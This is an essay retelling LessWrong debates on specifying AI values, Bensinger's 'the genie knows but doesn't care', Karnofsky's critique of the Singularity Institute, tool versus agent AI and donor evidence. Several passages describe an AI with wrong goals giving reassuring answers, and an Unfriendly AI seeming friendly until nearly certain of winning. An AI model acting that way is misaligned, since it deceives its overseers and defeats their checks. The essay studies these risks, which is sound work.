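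TheOtherDave made a remark in a digression from this example. A commenter who admitted to not knowing what TheOtherDave meant guessed that people once saw sexual preference as a taste, like disliking broccoli, and only fairly recently began to treat it as an identity. Another reader objected that a speech in Plato's *Symposium* already treats it as an identity. If the guess was right, the remark complicates Goetz's example. An AI extrapolating hostility to gay people would have to decide whether the hostility was toward certain acts or toward a kind of person, and people from different periods might describe it differently.

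Goetz thought the most important objection was that maximizing present human values would stop better ones from ever evolving. A reader asked what "better" could mean except better by some set of values, and added that if people value the evolution of values, an AI maximizing their values will allow for it. This is a good answer if the AI's goals include that value, but if the programmers left it out, Goetz's fear is justified for the same reason as in the story of the Outcome Pump.

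### Knowing what people mean

In a comment on the wishes essay, one reader argued that most of this difficulty is imaginary. A superintelligence told to make paperclips must know that its makers don't want it to kill anyone, or it would hardly be superintelligent. Its makers can therefore tell it to make paperclips in the way they mean. They can also ask how it plans to do it, and give the order only if they like the answer.

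Rob Bensinger replied to this argument in a 2013 post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Its narrator asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The narrator reasons that the AI can't have been too stupid to understand or too weak to obey, and that nobody made it hateful, so the disaster is impossible. The narrator overlooks the possibility that the AI understands the wish perfectly but has no motive to grant it. The instruction "Make them in the way I mean" works only if the machine's designers have already built it to act on what the speaker means.

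One commenter under the post still maintained that a sufficiently capable AI would very likely not be confused about what it was meant to do. A critic answered that this conflates what programmers want, the objective they state, and the code they write. For example, they might want healthy patients, state the objective as fewer tumours, and write code that counts the tumours on hospital scans. The machine could understand all three without confusion and still break the scanners, because only the code determines what it tries to do.

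The original suggestion is still partly right, because the designers might not need to list human values if they could make the AI's goal refer to whatever they mean and let the AI work out the details. That specification could be much shorter, but the designers would still have to decide whose meaning counts, at what time, and whether the AI may persuade people to mean something easier to achieve. For someone with preferences like TheOtherDave's, the goal might also refer to several incompatible things. Asking the AI about its plans would catch honest misunderstandings, but an AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to give a reassuring answer.

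In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the wishes essay denying that it predicted AI would fail to understand people, which is how it is often remembered. He also pointed out that its central example isn't an AI. In a longer comment, he explained that the essay is about how much information has to get into a system's preferences, as opposed to its beliefs. He guessed a few tens of thousands of bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and used 13,333 as a stand-in. He wrote that the essay doesn't rule out that people might be able to type in the answers by hand. At ten seconds each, 13,333 answers would take about 37 hours. The essay leaves open how hard it is to find the right questions and to make a machine act on the answers.

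The text supports his reading, since the Pump has no beliefs that could be mistaken. But it doesn't refute the critics who replied to him, who agreed that knowing and caring are different but said that language models do both to a large extent. Another reader restated cubefox's claim as saying that these models actually carry out the instructions people intend. The same reader asked Yudkowsky how capable an AI would have to be before problems began, and whether he would change his mind if a model as able as a top human professional did as people intended and let them shut it down. Without an answer, it is hard to say what evidence would count against his view. Another reader observed that machines had learned to understand human values before becoming powerful enough to be lethal, so developers could now train them to act on that understanding. This reader added that such training might produce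 real concern, but might also produce deception.

One of the critics also conceded that a model can understand a request and still not do what was asked. The critic's example was that language models tend to write a rhyming poem when asked for one that doesn't rhyme, even though they may understand the request. This is a harmless version of the gap that Bensinger described, although the model may simply fail to apply its understanding while it writes.

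## The debate over the Singularity Institute's strategy

If human values are as hard to specify as Yudkowsky thought, an organisation that tries to build a Friendly AI might do more harm than good. Readers had repeatedly asked the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute. GiveWell's co-executive director, Karnofsky (2012), replied in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that GiveWell would not recommend the institute, partly because he thought its arguments would increase the risk of an AI catastrophe if people accepted them.

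Only one exchange in the threads that followed can be traced to TheOtherDave, and it is about whether donors had reason to believe the institute could do what it promised.

### Would an expert-checked Friendly AI be safe?

Karnofsky's estimate of a more than 90 per cent chance of disaster assumes that the institute has done everything it hoped to do. It has built a superintelligence, and the hundred experts have checked the institute's formal argument that the machine's goal is Friendly. He thought the plan could still fail in several ways. The proof could contain a mistake, as proofs about encryption security still do after decades of practice. It could be valid but use a definition of safety that doesn't match what the programmers meant. What they meant could itself be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Or the goal could be fine but the machine's model of the world wrong, which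 might not show until the machine had already changed a great deal.

He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, and it takes a good deal of pessimism to reach it. If each of those four things has a 56 per cent chance of being right, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are right is

0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10.

At 90 per cent each, the combined probability is about 66 per cent. But Karnofsky relied mostly on a broader intuition that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them as they go. One reader objected that nobody had proposed to skip testing. That may be true, but tests on a weak system can miss errors that only matter in a powerful one, and Yudkowsky himself expected an Unfriendly AI to seem friendly until it was nearly certain of winning. The 90 per cent is a guess, but someone who accepts the institute's view that even a small error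 can be fatal will find it hard to dismiss.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added other difficulties, such as that an AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic picture of what the world contains. He argued that not trying is worse, because people would then almost certainly get an Unfriendly AI, and that a 10 per cent chance of survival is worth taking if the alternative is 1 per cent.

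This assumes that nothing else would prevent an Unfriendly AI. A commenter pointed out that Muehlhauser had treated managing AI risk and building a Friendly AI as the same thing, although many people think governments could ban dangerous research. Muehlhauser replied that nuclear weapons need rare material and heavy equipment, which inspectors can track to some degree, while AI research needs only "a few computers". He also doubted that anyone could recognise dangerous code before it was written. The remark about computers no longer fits the leading models, which companies train in large data centres, but dangerous systems are still difficult to recognise.

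Muehlhauser's answer also assumes that a failed attempt is no worse than no attempt. Under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, one reader gave a universe without any minds a value of 0 and argued that a botched Friendly AI could produce something lower. A paperclip maximizer has no particular interest in people, but a machine with a slightly wrong goal about people might keep them alive in terrible conditions. Another reader thought the easiest way to build an evil AI would be to aim for a Friendly one and get the sign of something wrong. Suppose an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 5 per cent chance of one worth −300, and otherwise everyone dies. Its expected value is

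0.10 × 100 + 0.05 × (−300) = −5,

which is worse than certain extinction. The 5 per cent is invented, however, and when someone in the thread asked for reasons to think that aiming for Friendliness makes such outcomes likelier, the answer was a list of links to earlier discussions.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought a safer kind of machine, which he called tool AI, was available. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximize some quantity P, given the data they have. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A, its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. The tool isn't programmed to maximize P in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick the user.

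He answered some obvious worries. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting them instead of collecting them itself. If programmers want a tool to improve itself, they can have it stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. He also thought that a generally intelligent tool could help researchers work out what a Friendly goal would be, perhaps well enough to make all earlier work on the question irrelevant.

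The institute left Yudkowsky to answer this part of the critique. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) preferred to call such machines "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". According to Muehlhauser's summary, he argued that they have hidden dangers and that making one safe takes much the same expertise as making an agent safe. For instance, a planning tool still has to model the world and find the user in that model.

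A tool can be dangerous because of what its display leaves out. Suppose someone asks it how to end malaria and it finds a plan with a million steps. Nobody can read them all, so the tool has to select which consequences to mention. If its selection rules omit something people care about, such as their autonomy, the user may approve a plan that destroys it. *Tools versus agents* concludes that these rules take the place of the "friendly utility function" in an agent. Comparing several summaries doesn't solve the problem, because people don't know what the summaries omit. *Tools versus agents* grants that spot checks would make a tool better than a free agent, but doesn't consider them much of a security measure.

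This objection is strong when a plan would transform the world, but weak when the user can check the answer independently. A driver can check a route against the road, and a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whatever found it. Karnofsky's proposal to use tools for research on Friendly AI therefore partly withstands the objection. Muehlhauser conceded as much, writing that a Friendly AI team might well use tools if it found a safe way to do so.

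An unsigned commenter dismissed the distinction between tools and agents as tangential, arguing that if a person with a tool and an agent acting without one would both achieve goal G efficiently, what matters is whether G is a good goal. Someone replied that the person probably already has a moral sense, so programmers wouldn't have to formalize one, and that if almost everyone has the tool, people can keep one another in check. The unsigned commenter accepted both points but thought human morality was so unreliable that it might be best if neither system ever became that powerful.

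### Should someone build a Friendly AI first?

Muehlhauser also argued that the power of agents gives teams an incentive to build them. Even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had considered such a race, but he thought a team prepared to ignore ordinary caution to get ahead would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He therefore favoured security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

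Another unsigned comment stated the disagreement more clearly than either of them. It said the institute's mission makes sense if the best way to stop a badly built AI is to build a Friendly one with that goal among its others. Judging which way is best means weighing how effective a Friendly AI would be against how dangerous it is to build, and the commenter took Karnofsky to be saying that tool AI is the better option on those terms.

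As with the careless programmers in Yudkowsky's failed utopia, the answer depends on what would happen otherwise. If Karnofsky's 90 per cent is right, tools and security measures are the better plan as long as they are less likely to fail than that. They might be more likely to fail, because they have to work every year. A 5 per cent risk each year that some team launches an Unfriendly AI adds up to about 90 per cent after 45 years, whereas Muehlhauser expected a successful Friendly AI to prevent such disasters for good. But people could spend those years using tools to improve their understanding, and a later attempt might have much better odds. The case for building a Friendly AI first is therefore strongest if takeoff is near and security measures are weak, which is also when a team would have the least time to get it right.

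### TheOtherDave's doubts about the institute

People can agree that somebody should work on Friendly AI and still disagree about who should get the money. Muehlhauser had written that the institute could reduce AI risk more efficiently than other groups in several ways. TheOtherDave replied in the comments under *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, although they "had been intending to sit this one out". The copies of the comment omit their name, but another commenter, Mass_Driver, names TheOtherDave while agreeing with it, and TheOtherDave refers to it as their own in later replies.

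TheOtherDave wrote that it takes extraordinary evidence to support the extraordinary claim that an organisation is exceptionally good at using money to reduce existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential). The institute's case, as they understood it, was that it was better suited than anyone else because it was focused on the right problem, "even though you can't really tell", since for now it was building a movement. On this account, it would turn to the problem once it had a few million dollars and some superhero mathematicians.

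The tone is sarcastic, but the restatement is close to what Muehlhauser had written. He had explained that a research team would need exceptional recruits and at least a few million dollars a year, so the institute spent most of its effort on attracting people, with work such as Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction. He did object that he hadn't attributed the institute's advantage to its focus on the right problem.

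To make the promise credible, TheOtherDave suggested that the institute publish a detailed plan for its first six months with the money and the mathematicians, including how it would check after three months that it was still working on the right problem. It could then collect donations in an escrow fund modelled on Kickstarter, which returns backers' money if a project misses its funding target. People who doubted the institute's ability to organise the work could support the plan without waiting for proof that they were wrong.

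The plan was a good answer to the worry that movement-building would never give way to research. But refunding donors when too few people donate doesn't protect them from an organisation that raises the money and then drifts from its goals. To guard against that, the fund would have to release money in stages as the institute met its own criteria. Muehlhauser called the idea promising, but said it would probably take 40 to 100 hours and that he couldn't do more without more resources. TheOtherDave sympathised, and wrote that it might help him not to expect that a human amount of effort could persuade people to donate large sums.

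Mass_Driver raised a difficulty that no escrow fund would solve. A doctor who expects 10 per cent of a group of patients to have heart attacks within ten years, and sees only 5 per cent, has some evidence that the treatment works. But suppose that $5 million lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The most likely result is no catastrophe either way, and a quiet decade is only

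0.992 ÷ 0.990 ≈ 1.002

times as likely if the money worked. Donors could check that the institute had done the research it promised, but not that the research had made anyone safer. Mass_Driver presented this as agreement with TheOtherDave, who replied that the point was "rather different from mine".

Yudkowsky objected to the demand for extraordinary evidence. He wrote that nobody needs such evidence to believe in global warming, despite its enormous consequences, because standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide traps heat. TheOtherDave answered that they had instead been referring to the claim that the institute was better at reducing existential risk than any other charity, which was unlikely at the outset because such a claim is false of most organisations.

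How unlikely depends on which organisations one counts. Among 1,000 charities, at most one can be the best, so with nothing else to go on the odds for the institute are 1 to 999. Evidence that is a hundred times likelier if the institute is the best than if it isn't raises the probability to

100 ÷ (100 + 999) ≈ 9 per cent.

But Muehlhauser had named only two organisations as working most directly on AI risk, the institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If the two start at even odds, the same evidence gives a 99 per cent probability that the institute is the better one, though both could still be achieving little.

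TheOtherDave accepted that charities in general might be the wrong comparison, but expected GiveWell and most donors to use it anyway. The institute could try to change their minds, focus on donors who already disagreed with the comparison, offer enough evidence to convince even the sceptics, or find funding other than donations. When Yudkowsky asked why anyone would compare the institute with charities that don't claim to reduce existential risk, TheOtherDave asked whether GiveWell wasn't doing exactly that. Yudkowsky left that debate to others, but Muehlhauser confirmed that Karnofsky was comparing the institute with every kind of giving opportunity, so TheOtherDave was right about what the institute had to show GiveWell.

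TheOtherDave also noticed that most of Muehlhauser's reasons for trusting the institute described how hard its task was. He had listed the public's short time horizons, the subject's resemblance to science fiction and the tiny pool of possible researchers, and said the institute had lots of experience with such issues. TheOtherDave suggested he show that these issues, more than the technical problems, were the main obstacles, and that experience had made the institute good at overcoming them. Muehlhauser replied that he had only been arguing for improving the institute rather than starting a new one. TheOtherDave said they had misunderstood and found that case "pretty compelling". This was a narrow concession, since a donor could prefer the institute to a new one and still give to neither. They also praised his series on how the institute could spend money to reduce AI risk, because it made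 the plans more concrete.

### Agents in 2026

Muehlhauser was right about the incentives. By late 2026 the leading AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and companies compete to make them more capable. After the release of the language model GPT-3, one LessWrong commenter thought the line between tools and agents had turned out to be hard to draw. Karnofsky had expected that programmers could leave out the instructions to act, but the commenter thought agency was hard to keep out of any system with interesting capabilities.

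Developers do get some of the feedback that Karnofsky wanted, because they can test and release one model before they build a stronger one.
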